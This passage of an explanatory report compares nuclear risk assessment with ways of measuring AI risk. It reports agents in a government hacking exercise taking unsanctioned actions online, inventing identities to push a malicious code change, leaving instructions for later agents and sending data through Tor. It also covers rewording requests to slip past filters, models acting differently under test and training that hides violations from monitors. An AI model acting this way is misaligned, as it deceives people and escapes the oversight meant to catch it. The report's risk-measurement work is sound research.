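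In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms. The analysts think the decreases are partly an artifact, because the simulated experts sometimes gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean. For ransomware against small firms, the human experts estimated much larger increases than the simulated ones did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their method is most useful for finding which step the experts disagree about, which a single overall rating would hide.

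### Capability thresholds in place of risk thresholds

AI developers mostly rely on a simpler measure. They test whether a model has a dangerous capability, and promise stronger safeguards if it does. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defends a version of this approach and distinguishes it from a risk threshold, which limits risk directly. For example, a risk threshold might prohibit a model from raising the probability of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a given number of percentage points.

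Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle but too hard to evaluate reliably for now. They recommend that companies set a risk threshold, use it to work out which capabilities would pose too much risk, and then base most decisions on tests for those capabilities. Ideally, regulators would set the risk thresholds, since they have more legitimacy to decide how much risk the public should bear. NRC staff justified core damage frequency as a surrogate for a health objective in a similar way.

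Their argument is sound as long as somebody does the middle step, and developers have mostly skipped it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, find that companies have produced their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification. They compare three companies' policies on cyberattacks:

- OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it can do much more against hardened systems without human help.
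- Google DeepMind has one level, for models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".
- Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. An earlier version said that the company had not yet worked out where to put one.

A model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's level describes what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes what would happen as a result.

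A capability is a state rather than a frequency. It indicates what a determined person could do with the model, but not how many people will try or how often they will succeed. It is closer to the amount of radioactive material in a core than to a CDF, because it reflects the size of the hazard. Testers can measure it with benchmarks or with a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into. Anterola and colleagues use results from a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Such tests are repeatable, but a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

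The harm from a given capability also depends on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues calculate the extra harm from AI as the change in attempts × success × damage, then multiply it by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers. It is lower if only vetted customers have access, and it may be higher if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. In the invented ransomware example, AI adds about $10 million a year in ransoms. The same capability would add $2 million with a factor of 0.2 for vetted customers and $21 million with a factor of 2 for a downloadable model, yet both releases would fall on the same side of a threshold that doesn't account for access.

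### How often safeguards fail

A failure rate for safeguards would help fill this gap, because it predicts how much of a model's dangerous capability reaches people who would misuse it. Anterola and colleagues say the evidence behind their estimates is weakest on this point. Testers can measure the rate by sending a model requests it should refuse and counting how many get through.

The difficulty lies in choosing the requests. Suppose a filter misses 1 percent of harmful requests. If an attacker rewords the same request 100 times, and each version has an independent 1 percent chance, the probability that at least one gets through is

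1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker who learns from each refusal would do better than that, and could then post the successful wording for others to copy. This problem doesn't arise for a diesel generator with a 1 percent failure rate, because grid failures aren't deliberately repeated until one coincides with a fault.

Adding a second filter may help less than expected. If each filter misses 1 percent of requests and the misses are independent, only 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. But developers may train both filters on similar examples, so the two could miss some of the same requests. If a fifth of each filter's misses are shared with the other, the beta-factor formula from Level 1 gives about 1 in 500, about twenty times as many.

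A filter that blocks nearly everything can also have a low failure rate, so developers would have to report how many legitimate requests it blocks. The measure means little for a model that anyone can download and alter, because a user can remove the filter.

### Unsanctioned actions by agents

Agents may go beyond their instructions, a risk that safeguards against misuse don't address. One possible measure of this risk is the number of unauthorized actions per million hours of agent operation. Developers would search agents' logs for unauthorized actions and divide their number by the hours of operation. They would also need to estimate how many violations their monitors miss, since a monitor that catches only half of them would make the measured rate half the true one. The measure would not include harm done by an agent that follows a criminal's instructions.

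In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a count of such actions in its *Incident Report*. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented several identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs.

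Ten out of 122 is 8.2 percent. If the runs were independent and alike, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 4 to 15 percent. At a true rate of 4 percent, 10 or more such runs would turn up only about one time in forty, and at 15 percent, 10 or fewer would be about as unlikely. The runs were not alike, however. AISI attributes two of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which gives the following breakdown:

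| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| **All** | **122** | **10** | **8%** | **4–15%** |

The overall 8 percent depends on the mix of models, and more runs with Mythos 5 would probably have raised it. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used. Ten runs that influenced each other provide less information than ten independent ones, so the intervals are too narrow.

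Even a precise figure would be a conditional probability rather than a frequency. It would be the chance that an agent takes an unsanctioned action when it has a difficult hacking task, open internet access, and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that they needed this instruction. The corresponding number in a PSA would be the probability of core damage after a loss of grid power, and an analyst would still need to know how often the grid fails to calculate how often such damage would occur.

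Everyday tasks are less likely than AISI's tests to prompt an unsanctioned action, but there are far more of them. If the chance per task were 100,000 times lower than in the tests, a billion tasks a year would still produce about 800 such actions. Nobody knows whether 100,000 is the right factor. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is in other settings, and that it sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

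Converting the result to a rate per hour would require assuming how long the runs lasted and choosing what to count as an event. If the runs lasted ten hours on average, 10 bad runs in 1,220 hours would be about 8,200 per million hours. Counting the 19 actions separately would give nearly 16,000. But most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and counting that activity as one event would give a much lower rate. The choice of unit can therefore change the rate several times over, just as Fukushima can be counted as one accident or three damaged cores.

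### Precursors graded by severity

A simple count gives the same weight to a stray message as to an attempt to plant malicious code in public software. Analysts could instead grade each event by the probability that the remaining defenses would also have failed and allowed serious harm, as the NRC does for reactors. Suppose a maintainer misses a malicious change one time in ten, and later checks fail to stop it half the time. An attempt like the one AISI reported would then score 0.05. An agent's public offer to work with other agents might score 0.0001, so 500 such offers would equal one such attempt.

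Graded precursors seem the most promising of these measures, because they start from events that happened and give most weight to the ones that came closest to disaster. They would best predict the kinds of accidents that have already partly occurred. Any yearly total would depend on a few serious events and on judgments about little-tested defenses. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance made the difference between failure and success. The probability that a volunteer will be vigilant is hard to estimate, particularly if malicious proposals become more common and reviewers get tired.

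The record of precursors would also be incomplete. AISI's security team noticed the problem because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent that avoided Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. A company with good monitoring will find more precursors than a careless one, and so may look more dangerous. Jackson and colleagues report that near misses involving AI are poorly documented and that companies have legal reasons not to disclose them. People at the workshop suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith, and a neutral body to collect reports, like NASA's confidential system for aviation.

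### Adversaries, rapid change and gaming

Unlike equipment faults, attackers look for a plant's weakest point. The NRC's two-reactor study leaves out sabotage altogether, but the fragility curves used for earthquakes offer a partial model for dealing with attackers. They separate a component's chance of failing at a given level of shaking from how often that shaking occurs. Testers could likewise report how often an AI safeguard fails against an amateur with an hour, an expert with a week, and a well-funded team with several months. A developer could measure this without knowing how many attackers of each kind exist. Testers would have to keep repeating the work, because the curve would go out of date as soon as someone published a method that let amateurs do what had taken an expert a week.

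Another objection is that AI systems change faster than their operating records accumulate. This problem is much more serious for rare disasters than for minor violations. If agents work for T hours without a violation, the 95 percent upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/T, so showing that the rate is below one per million hours takes three million hours without a violation. Ten thousand agents running continuously would accumulate those hours in less than two weeks. But to show in the same way that the whole group causes a catastrophe less than once in 10,000 years, the group would have to run for 30,000 years without one. If the developer replaces the model every four months, that is 90,000 times as long as any version stays in use.

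Analysts would have to calculate the risk of catastrophe from smaller events, as they do for reactors, and they could never check the final number directly. Jackson and colleagues propose checking parts of the risk model. In some trials, for example, novices attempt a hacking task with the help of an AI model, and analysts can compare the results with the success rates they assumed. Workshop participants also wanted analysts to update their risk models when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, as well as on a fixed schedule. This is reasonable, but it means that an agreed number may stop applying within months, whereas a reactor's CDF usually changes only when the plant, the data or the analysis does.

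The objection that developers may train their models to do well on the measure is harder to answer. A reactor owner can improve a calculated CDF by changing assumptions, but can't make the pumps work well only during tests. An AI developer might accidentally do something similar with a model. If a monitor flags certain actions and the developer trains the agent until the flags stop, the recorded rate falls whether the agent has stopped taking those actions or now takes them in ways the monitor misses.

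Outside testers who keep some of their tests secret would make this kind of gaming harder. Jackson and colleagues add that an organization that sells services to a developer should not later audit it. Using several measures would also help, since training that hides violations from one monitor may not hide them from human investigators. These steps would not remove the problem completely, which is a good reason not to base a company's permission to release a model on any single number.

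Supporters of these calculations argue more modestly that two risk models may give very different estimates of the expected damage and still identify the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most. Regulatory Guide 1.174 relies on a similar advantage when it compares a plant before and after a change. A measure of AI risk could likewise be good enough to rank safeguards long before it is good enough to set a limit on risk.

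### Numerical limits as of October 2026

No major developer or regulator appears to have adopted a numerical limit on the frequency of serious harm from AI. None of the three companies' cyber thresholds includes one. Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm but gives no amount. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues still described thresholds in the field as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

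The numbers in AI laws cover the size of a disaster but not how often one may happen. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern catastrophic risks, which they define by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A point on an F-N curve also needs a frequency. Without one, a developer can't tell whether the law allows a 1 in 100 chance of such an event each year or only 1 in a million. Average losses don't show which risks meet the legal definition. A 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion attack has the same average loss, $10 million a year, as a hundred ransoms of $100,000 each year, but only the attack is close to the legal threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to estimate and model the most serious risks with "state of the art" methods, which it does not specify.

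Anterola and colleagues want companies to adopt common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit. For cyberattacks, they would state the threshold as expected harm per year. For AI that automates AI research, they propose watching for a break in the trend of AI progress, because they can't tie that risk to a particular path to harm. They call the inputs to their cyber calculation illustrative, and found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.
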